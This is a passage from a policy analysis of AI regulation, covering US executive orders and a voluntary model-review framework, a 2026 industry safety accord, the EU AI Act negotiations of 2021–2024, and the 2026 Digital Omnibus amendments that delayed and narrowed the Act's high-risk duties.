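There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass, and descriptions of attack methods could help criminals. But Tillipman points out that the government could publish the general standard and its procedures without revealing the questions. She would have preferred the civilian centre to run the public part, with the NSA supplying classified information about threats.

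Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Federal agencies also face a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The suit may help get the framework disclosed, but the order itself will be hard to enforce in court because it expressly creates no enforceable rights.

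On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a separate accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee the power to make sure problems are fixed.

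The accord is broader than Order 14409, since it covers biological and chemical threats and whether models behave as their developers intend. It is also public, so outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. But it adds no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

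### What outlives a revocation

Published standards survive the revocation of an order fairly easily. In July 2024 NIST issued, under Order 14110, a guide to the risks of generative AI, and organizations could keep using it after the order was revoked. A new administration can still change such guidance, as when the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI framework.

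Signed agreements also survived the revocation. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal testing centre evaluate their models. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had renegotiated those agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. The agreements were voluntary, so they probably lasted because both sides found them useful.

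A finished rule is harder to remove than a proposed one because an agency usually has to repeal it through a new rulemaking. The visa rule and the company-reporting rule illustrate the difference. But a finished rule is vulnerable if nobody has started to comply with it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips, with most duties due to begin that May. Two days before those duties were to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

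It is perhaps most surprising that habits within agencies survived, given how poorly agencies complied with the early orders. Trump's 2020 order introduced inventories of AI uses, Congress put them into law in 2022, and both Biden's memo and the Trump memo that replaced it kept them. By 2025 agencies had staff whose job was to prepare the inventories. The chief AI officer positions also survived, partly because a president who wants agencies to use more AI benefits from having officials who promote it.

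A measure's survival depended less on its form than on whether the next administration had its own use for it. Agreements, inventories and research computing all served Trump's aims in some way, but mandatory company reporting did not, at least in January 2025. The reporting requirement also had no final rule or dedicated statute to protect it.

### Executive orders on the four tests

Most of the safety provisions in these orders fail at least one test, and none had its own secure funding. The rules for agencies' own use of AI have the best record, because they are still in force and many agencies took steps to carry them out.

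| Provision | In force | Money | Carried out | Original substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reporting, Order 14110 | No, revoked January 2025 | No dedicated appropriation | Briefly; the permanent rule was never finished | Lost |
| Safeguards for agencies' AI | Yes, under M-25-21 | Agencies' ordinary budgets | Partly; many agencies set up governance bodies | Testing kept; discrimination and notice duties lost |
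| DNA screening | Uncertain after the 2025 instruction to revise it | No dedicated appropriation | Framework published in 2024; replacement late | Purpose kept, with stronger penalties promised |
| Security and evaluation terms for data centres, Order 14141 | No, revoked July 2025 | Developers would have paid | Apparently never reached a lease | Lost |
| Voluntary model reviews, Order 14409 | Yes, for agencies; companies may refuse | Existing budgets only | Framework finished, but secret | Access cut from 90 days to 30 before signing |

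The model reviews are hard to assess because the public cannot read the framework. OpenAI's delayed launch suggests that the government has more influence over releases than Order 14409 gives it, and companies may be accepting demanding tests in private. But a later president could end the reviews by signing a new order, and the public might never learn what the tests found.

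## The EU AI Act negotiations of 2021 to 2024: what was traded for agreement

The EU AI Act needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, and the bargaining took more than two and a half years. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and their negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024.

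### A market law with safety duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 1*, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation.

Negotiators fought over even the statement of purpose in Article 1. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain sent to the other member states on 24 November while it held the Council presidency, shows the competing drafts side by side. The Commission's draft of the article had no statement of purpose. Parliament added one that gave equal weight to the uptake of AI and protection from its harms, and did not mention the internal market. Spain's version put the market first and moved protection into a "while ensuring"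 clause, where it remained in the final Act.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the AI Act rests on two treaty articles, one on the internal market and one on data protection. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the data protection article supports only three limits on law enforcement, including the one on live facial recognition. The Act's other bans all rest on the internal market article.

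Under the Council of the EU's general approach (2022), its agreed negotiating position, the Act would stop member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI unless the Act itself allowed them to. This is close to preemption in the United States. If negotiators in Brussels weakened a duty on AI companies, a national parliament therefore usually could not restore it.

### Four provisions across four texts

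The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. The table tracks four of the most disputed provisions.

| Provision | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose AI | None | Some high-risk duties, with details left to later rules | Duties on the models themselves, written into the law | Basic duties on most models, and more on those with "systemic risk" |
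| Exemption for systems in listed high-risk uses, Article 6(3) | None | If the output is "purely accessory" to a decision | If the system poses no significant risk of harm | If it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions; never for profiling |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | None | None | Organizations that use high-risk systems, public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance |
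| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions that cover 32 types of crime | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned without exception | Banned, with exceptions that cover 16 types of crime |

### The exemption for listed high-risk uses

Under the Commission's proposal, every AI system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The Council thought this would cover systems that were unlikely to do serious harm, so it exempted those with only an accessory role in a decision.

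By September 2023 Parliament and the Council of the EU both accepted some kind of filter to exempt some listed systems from high-risk status. In a note that month, the Council's Spanish presidency proposed to treat listed systems as high-risk by default but let a provider (the company that develops or sells the system) decide that its own product was an exception. The provider would have to document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities could make random checks. Parliament was generally the stricter side, but here it asked for criteria that would give providers more freedom. The two sides agreed on the mechanism on 24 October.

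The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. So a program that sorts job applications into folders by language could be exempt, but one that scores applicants on their likely performance could not.

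The law firm Freshfields says this lets providers "self-declare" that their system is not high-risk. No authority has to agree before the product goes on sale. The profiling rule keeps many of the most worrying systems under the high-risk rules, and registration gives inspectors a list to work from. But an inspector has to notice a doubtful entry, ask for the file and disagree with the company, which requires staff and expertise. A company that wrongly exempts its product avoids all the duties on high-risk systems, so this concession could weaken several safety provisions at once.

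### Rights assessments and police cameras

Parliament wanted organizations to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it might affect people's fundamental rights. The Council's position contained no such duty. In its note of 24 November, the Spanish presidency told the other governments that accepting some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal, and that the issue was closely linked to the bans and the exceptions for police.

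Spain suggested a "light version" of the fundamental rights impact assessment. It would drop a six-week consultation and apply only to public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest, and only to matters that other legal duties did not already cover. The final duty, set out in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, is slightly broader because it also covers credit scoring and life and health insurance. It still leaves out most private employers, so if a city government and a supermarket chain use the same software to screen job applicants, only the city has to assess the software's effects on applicants' rights.

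This provision may be easier to strengthen later than most. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duty on public bodies is a minimum, so member states can demand more of their own authorities. It describes providers' duties as fully harmonised and built mainly around the free circulation of AI products.

The Commission had proposed to ban police from using facial recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except to find victims of crime, prevent imminent threats and pursue suspects. The Council widened the exceptions, for example by adding threats to critical infrastructure, while Parliament removed them all.

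Spain offered a package that the Council of the EU circulated on 17 October 2023. The governments would accept narrower exceptions to the ban than the Commission had proposed, and Parliament would give up most of its additional bans. Spain suggested cutting the list of crimes from 32 to 16 and limiting searches for victims to cases such as abduction and human trafficking. The final ban, as given in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, is close to this, although it also allows police to search for missing persons. Spain had also suggested requiring a court's permission, but the Act accepts approval from an independent administrative authority as well.

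Parliament secured parts of the other bans it had proposed. It had wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, but won a ban only in workplaces and schools. It also won a ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and narrower limits than it had sought on predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Spain proposed classifying as high-risk several of the practices that governments refused to ban.

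WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that the ban on live facial recognition covers police use of the systems but not their sale, so a European company can still develop one and sell it to police forces that qualify for an exception.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use, and a model with hundreds of possible uses did not fit this scheme. France, which held the Council presidency in early 2022, was the first to try to fill the gap. It drafted a definition and requirements for general purpose systems that member states discussed that May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, days before the Council adopted its position.

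The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk product, and left the details to later rules over which governments would have the final say. Parliament instead wanted duties on the underlying "foundation models" before anyone built them into a product.

Suppose a small German company builds hiring software on an American AI model. The Act treats the software as high-risk, so the company has to document how it works and manage its risks. It can do this properly only if the American developer tells it how the model was trained and tested. If the Act put no duties on the developer, much of the burden would fall on the smaller company.

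Spain's plan of 17 October would have required every developer to document and evaluate its model and inform the companies building on it. "Very capable" models would also have faced checks by independent auditors and testing by outside experts vetted by a new AI Office inside the Commission. As a last resort, the Office could have suspended a model.

This plan soon ran into trouble. In mid-November several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the stricter tier, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarizes its main points:

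- The Act would set no rules for foundation models, because the risks came from how people applied AI and not from the technology itself.
- Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets on each model, with its intended uses and the results of studies of bias.
- A European body would oversee AI governance and write guidelines.
- Authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

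Euractiv (2023) reported that even then the three governments wanted an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment before creating any penalties. TechInformed, citing Reuters, quoted them as opposing "un-tested norms".

The paper reflected industrial interests as well as a legal theory. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were among the few European companies developing foundation models, and critics attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from them. A reasonable argument for sparing such companies is that a legal team and a testing programme take up a much larger share of a young company's budget than of Google's or Microsoft's, so strict rules could entrench the American lead.

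But Spain had reserved the most expensive duties for very capable models and widely used products, which would mostly have come from the richest developers. Exempting all model developers would also have helped the American ones and harmed the many European companies that build on their models. And a code of conduct with no initial penalties would have given developers little reason to reveal embarrassing test results.

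Parliament refused to give way. Three days before the paper came out, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said that leaving the rules to a later body might break the deadlock but was "not the desired scenario". After it came out, an anonymous Parliament official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war." On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be seen as a historic failure.

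### The two-tier compromise

On the same day, the Council of the EU circulated a new Spanish compromise. It kept binding duties and two tiers but dropped the vetted outside testers and independent audits. Spain described the obligations as "very limited" and made codes of practice the main way to comply. EU ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*, and the last trilogue began five days later.

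| | Spain, 17 October | Three-country paper, 18 November | Spain, 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Documentation, evaluation, information for companies building on the model, copyright | Published technical sheets under a code | Much the same as in October | Documentation, information and copyright, with an exemption for some open-source models |
| Most capable models | Outside testing, risk mitigation, independent audits | No separate tier | Risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The November duties, plus evaluation and adversarial testing |
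| Threshold for the upper tier | Computing power expected of the leading models of 2024–25 | None | 10^26 operations, or 10,000 business users in the EU | 10^25 operations |
| Enforcement | AI Office, which could suspend a model | No sanctions at first | AI Office | AI Office, with fines |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

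Lowering the training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations meant the final Act could reach models that already existed or were about to appear, while most European start-ups remained in the lower tier. Few if any models had yet passed 10^26, the threshold President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also used. The European Commission has estimated that training a model at 10^25 costs tens of millions and that only a handful of companies make such models. At the same price per operation, training one at 10^26 would cost hundreds of millions.

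The number of operations used to train a model is easy to verify but is only a rough guide to danger. A developer may build an equally capable model with less computing, and falling computing prices will push less remarkable models past the threshold. The Act therefore requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary.

Parliament won on the central question of whether to regulate the models at all, but the three governments got some of what they wanted. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act itself, scheduled fines for model developers to start a year after their duties. The duties are still law, and a company that rejects the code has to show the Commission that it complies in another way.

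### What industry received

Negotiators had settled most of the chapter on innovation by July 2023, well before they agreed on facial recognition or foundation models. The chapter's main instrument is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies develop and test new AI systems under an authority's supervision. The Commission included sandboxes in its 2021 proposal, and the final Act requires every member state to set one up or join another's. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, though it remains liable for any damage.

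The Council also wanted companies to be able to test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Its version allowed tests of up to 12 months unless the authority objected within 30 days. To win Parliament's agreement, Spain proposed requiring the authority's approval (with silence counting as approval), cutting the limit to six months with one possible extension, and giving participants the right to have their data deleted. The final Act kept the approval step and the six-month limit, so the bargaining added safeguards to a measure meant for industry.

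Small firms received priority in the sandboxes, simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. A large company that uses a banned practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small firm faces the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. The Council had also wanted to exempt very small firms from the high-risk rules on credit scoring and insurance. In September 2023 Spain proposed dropping this exemption because the harm to a rejected borrower would not depend on the lender's size.

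Developers of open-source models, which others can freely use and modify, gained a partial exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they may be excused from some of the basic duties, but not from the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption helps small developers and researchers, and its limit makes sense because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

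BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' groups, praised the Council's narrower definition of AI and its approach to high-risk systems, but remained "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction. In a press release titled *Council of EU* (2022), the Council called its position a "delicate balance" that would boost innovation.

### Whether negotiation only diluted the safety provisions

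The final Act is weaker than Parliament's June 2023 position on general-purpose models, rights assessments and facial recognition, but stronger than the Commission's proposal on all three. The proposal contained no rights assessments or duties for general-purpose models, and its facial recognition exceptions for police were mostly wider. Only the Article 6(3) exemption clearly removed something the Commission had proposed.

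The list of banned practices also grew between the proposal and the final Act, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), which credits data protection authorities and civil society groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. A 2021 Council presentation had described the original bans as "deliberately narrow" so that they would not hinder innovation. The Council weakened several provisions, but it also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added life and health insurance to the high-risk list.

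Bargaining only partly explains the additions. ChatGPT's success made it hard to pass an AI law that ignored the technology behind it, and the Council had begun drafting rules for that technology even earlier. But the three-country paper shows that public attention alone would not have secured binding duties. Parliament could insist on them because the governments needed its consent to the whole law, including the police exceptions they cared about. Spain's handling of the rights assessment is the clearest evidence of such a trade.

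The negotiations strengthened the substance of the safety provisions but left them well short of what Parliament had asked for. The most serious loss was control over which systems count as high-risk, because companies now make the first decision themselves. How much this matters will depend on how often they exempt systems wrongly. There will be little evidence of that for some time, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that the duties on listed high-risk uses do not begin until December 2027.

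## The EU AI Act reopened: the delay and amendments of 2025 and 2026

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties on high-risk AI systems were to start later. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them by 16 months. It also gave makers of AI built into regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, an extra 12 months.

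### Fixed dates and late standards

The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms. A system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and its provider must manage the risks it poses. Technical standards were supposed to turn these phrases into tests that an engineer could run, in four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations that write European standards, to draft them. It did so in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025.
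2. Committees of experts, many of whom work for companies, negotiate the text.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

The start date did not depend on any of these steps, so the duties were still due in August 2026 even after the committees fell behind. In its omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission acknowledged that there were no harmonised standards for high-risk systems and reported delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products. By March 2026 it was still doubtful that key standards would be ready in time, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

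A company can comply without a standard, but it has to decide what "appropriate" means and risk the regulator disagreeing. Suppose a small firm sells software that grades exams. With a standard, it would know which errors to measure and what records to keep. Without one, it might pay lawyers to estimate what the law requires, and authorities in two countries might judge that estimate differently. Makers of some biometric systems had a bigger problem, because they may assess their own products only if they have applied the standards. Otherwise, they must use an approved outside assessor.

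The Commission was partly to blame. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* quotes a report in which Parliament's two lead negotiators listed late guidelines among the reasons for a delay. The Act also lets the Commission write substitute "common specifications" when standards are late, but those were not ready either. The Act set no penalty for standards bodies that missed their deadline, so companies faced most of the consequences.

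### The competitiveness agenda

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. Draghi argued that excessive regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage, a passage quoted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's (2026) briefing on the omnibus. EU leaders soon called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten omnibus packages to loosen or simplify existing laws on subjects from sustainability to defence, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI amendments were part of the seventh package.

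The Commission had earlier abandoned the AI liability directive, which it proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have allowed courts to presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to the harm, and to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

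A revised EU law on defective products fills part of this gap by covering software. It applies to death, injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software has usually suffered none of these. The withdrawal therefore mattered most for harms like this one, which many of the AI Act's listed uses can cause.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause to the AI Act itself. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

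### From proposal to publication

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to start. This put legislators under pressure, because the duties would take effect on schedule unless a new law passed first.

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own later that month by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they disagreed over AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

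Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

| Subject | Original Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support is ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
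| Start of duties for AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems that providers exempt from high-risk status | Required | Abolished | Required, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff understand AI well enough | The Commission and governments encourage companies to do this | Companies must support staff in learning, but need not guarantee any level |
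| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale have until 2 February 2027 | Systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Every member state has one by 2 August 2026 | Adds an optional EU-level sandbox | National deadline moves to 2 August 2027; EU-level sandbox kept |
| AI Office | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models and monitors systems that their developers build on them | Sole supervisor of those systems and of AI in very large platforms; later rules define its powers | Much the same, with exceptions such as policing and banking; the law itself sets its powers |

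Parliament and the Council restored several safeguards that the Commission had proposed removing, including the registration of systems that providers consider exempt. The Commission had called registration a disproportionate burden for systems that posed little risk. Under the final law, providers must still register these systems but no longer have to summarise why they think the systems are exempt, so inspectors using the register will find it harder to tell which companies to ask for their full reasoning.

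The omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore too generous when it describes the omnibus as rolling back nothing that was already in force. The delay also affected regulatory sandboxes, which are meant to help industry, by giving governments another year to open them.

### Why the legislators fixed the dates

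The Commission's conditional delay addressed the original problem fairly directly by linking the duties to the tools companies needed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that those tools were ready, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than under the final law. If it had never confirmed this, they would still have begun on 2 December 2027.

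Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism. Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty". VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time* describes a draft opinion in which Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee took a similar view. Under the mechanism, a company planning a product could not have known whether it had six months to prepare or more than a year. The Commission's decision could also have attracted lobbying, and companies with experts on the standards committees would have had some reason to work slowly.

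But the legislators took the latest dates the Commission had proposed and made them the only dates. This gave certainty but ruled out an earlier start. It also kept the original weakness, because the duties will again start on a fixed date whether or not the standards are ready. The preamble of the amending regulation states only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is available in time. Some of the guidance is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

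After one postponement, companies may expect another and delay preparing. If enough of them delay, they will have a stronger case for more time in 2027.

### A delay that exempts some systems for good

The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The original Act already contained this exemption, but postponing the start date extends it to more systems.

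Suppose a company launches hiring software in March 2027. Under the original timetable, the software would have had to meet the high-risk rules from its first day on sale. Now it does not have to meet them at launch or when they take effect in December 2027. The company can still sell the same design to new customers in 2030, because the exemption covers every copy of a design first sold before the rules took effect. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

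The exemption ends if a system's design changes significantly. Companies update software often, so the exemption's effect will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. For some systems, though, the omnibus has permanently removed protections rather than just delaying them.

The legislators could have avoided this by setting a compliance deadline for private high-risk systems launched during the delay. They set one for existing content-generating systems, whose providers got four extra months to start marking AI-generated content.

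### Narrower rules for products

AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. The omnibus excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would probably be excluded, while software that detects someone in the doorway would still be covered. This clarification seems sensible, though companies will make the initial judgement about their own products.

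The change for machinery is larger. The Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machines. Instead, the Commission must add similar requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The omnibus requires a consistent level of protection but includes no fallback that applies automatically if the Commission is late.

The Commission can also limit the Act's duties for other products where existing safety laws offer equal protection. The omnibus extends some benefits for small firms, including their lower cap on fines, to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees. For most violations by a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. The lower cap does not apply to mid-caps that use banned practices.

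### A ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women and of children. The omnibus was already moving through the legislature and had a firm deadline, so it was a convenient place for a response.

Before they began negotiating, the Council and Parliament both wanted to ban AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. The Council's March position included this ban and one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Parliament's committees proposed a ban on non-consensual images five days later, according to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026).

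The final law bans both kinds of material, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system designed to make such material, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and can easily and predictably produce it. So an app that undresses people in photos is illegal, but a general-purpose generator can stay on the market if its provider blocks such requests and responds when users get around the block. The ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

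The law also forbids organizations from using AI to make this material. The AI Act does not regulate people acting privately, so prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law against an individual who makes such images at home.

The ban gave supporters of the omnibus an achievement to point to besides deregulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, the centre-right lead negotiator, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her liberal counterpart, Michael McNamara, said he was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban. The ban may have attracted some votes, but the majorities were so large that the law probably would have passed without it.

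Unlike in most of the earlier cases, legislators here added a popular safety provision to a law meant mainly to reduce regulation. They did so within months because the harm was visible and few companies would defend the practice.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The duties on general-purpose AI models had a similar weakness, because developers were relying on a code of practice to explain how to comply. The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July. The Commission still let the duties begin on 2 August, as scheduled.

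The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The final code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most capable.

The safety chapter became weaker in some respects during drafting. An early draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. The final version requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Developers must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly makes up for the change.

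The code is stronger on outside testing, which negotiators had dropped from the Act. It calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models, but a developer can skip this if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must therefore show that it complies in its own way. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code in a formal EU act, which would have made it generally binding. The Commission must still publish its view of whether the code is adequate.

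Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Four months is too short a period to judge enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) points out that large penalties under the EU's data protection law came only after long investigations.

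The model duties were easier to start on time because they affected far fewer companies, and because the AI Office could organize the code and enforce the rules itself, without waiting for 27 governments to appoint authorities. The year between the duties and the fines also gave developers time to adjust without a delay to the law.

### The AI Office's new work and its budget

The omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, and impose daily penalties on those that do not cooperate. If a national authority asks the Office to investigate a company, the Office must say within four months whether it will.

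In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the new tasks, including an EU-level sandbox, would require 53 full-time posts. It could fill 15 by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to find. The final law says that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" but, like a US authorization without an appropriation, it specifies no amount and leaves the EU's normal budget process unchanged.

The Office may recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but it has to pay its investigators before it can prove a violation. Any fines go into the general EU budget.

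### Workable rules or a reward for lobbying

The law firm Lewis Silkin called the proposed changes "calibration, not capitulation". On this view, starting the duties in August 2026 would have imposed high costs for little safety, because companies would have had no agreed tests and some countries would have had no working authority to enforce the rules. Large firms could have paid for legal advice, while small ones might have left the market or ignored the law. Waiting could make the duties more effective once they begin.

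The firm also argued that heavy enforcement would not have begun immediately. If so, companies that made an honest attempt to comply would have faced little immediate risk, which somewhat weakens the case for delay. Regulators could also have started with warnings, or legislators could have postponed only the fines, as they had for general-purpose models.

Critics of the omnibus said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). The European consumer organization BEUC had earlier described the proposal as deregulation that benefited almost no one but the largest companies, according to Euronews (2025).

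The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, which gave critics another argument. It said the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. But there were alternatives, since Parliament and the Council soon chose a different kind of delay and restored the registration duty. The Commission estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million but made no comparable estimate of the harm that applying the duties earlier might have prevented.

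Industry did not get everything it wanted. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but also wanted a higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk. The omnibus did not change the threshold. The companies that asked for a two-year pause did not get one for the rules on general-purpose models.

The late standards justified some delay, but not permanently excusing systems launched during it from the duties, or dropping the requirement that companies summarize their reasons for an exemption. Those changes make compliance cheaper without making the rules more workable. The Commission and the standards bodies also created much of the problem by missing their own deadlines, and lobbyists had more influence because they could point to a real failure.

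### The AI Act on the four tests

| Provision | In force | Money | Carried out | Original substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses | No, start in December 2027 | Depends on national authorities, some of which were set up late | Not yet; supporting standards were late | Main duties kept, but more existing systems are exempt |
| High-risk duties for products | No, start in August 2028 | Same | Not yet | Narrowed; machinery moved to separate rules |
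| General-purpose model duties | Yes, since August 2025 | AI Office, with no guaranteed sum | Code published and widely signed; fines possible since August 2026 | Kept |
| AI literacy | Yes, since February 2025 | No dedicated money | Depends on each company | Weakened |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes, and for older systems since 2 December 2026 | No dedicated money | Too early to judge | Kept, after a short delay for older systems |
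| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | No dedicated money | Too early to judge | New in 2026 |

The high-risk duties do worst on the tests, although they were the centre of the original Act. They are not in force, and nobody can yet enforce them. Their substance is mostly intact on paper, and they could still pass more of the tests if the standards arrive well before December 2027. The general-purpose model duties, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed in 2023, have done much better.

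## State laws: California, Texas and Utah compared with Colorado and New York

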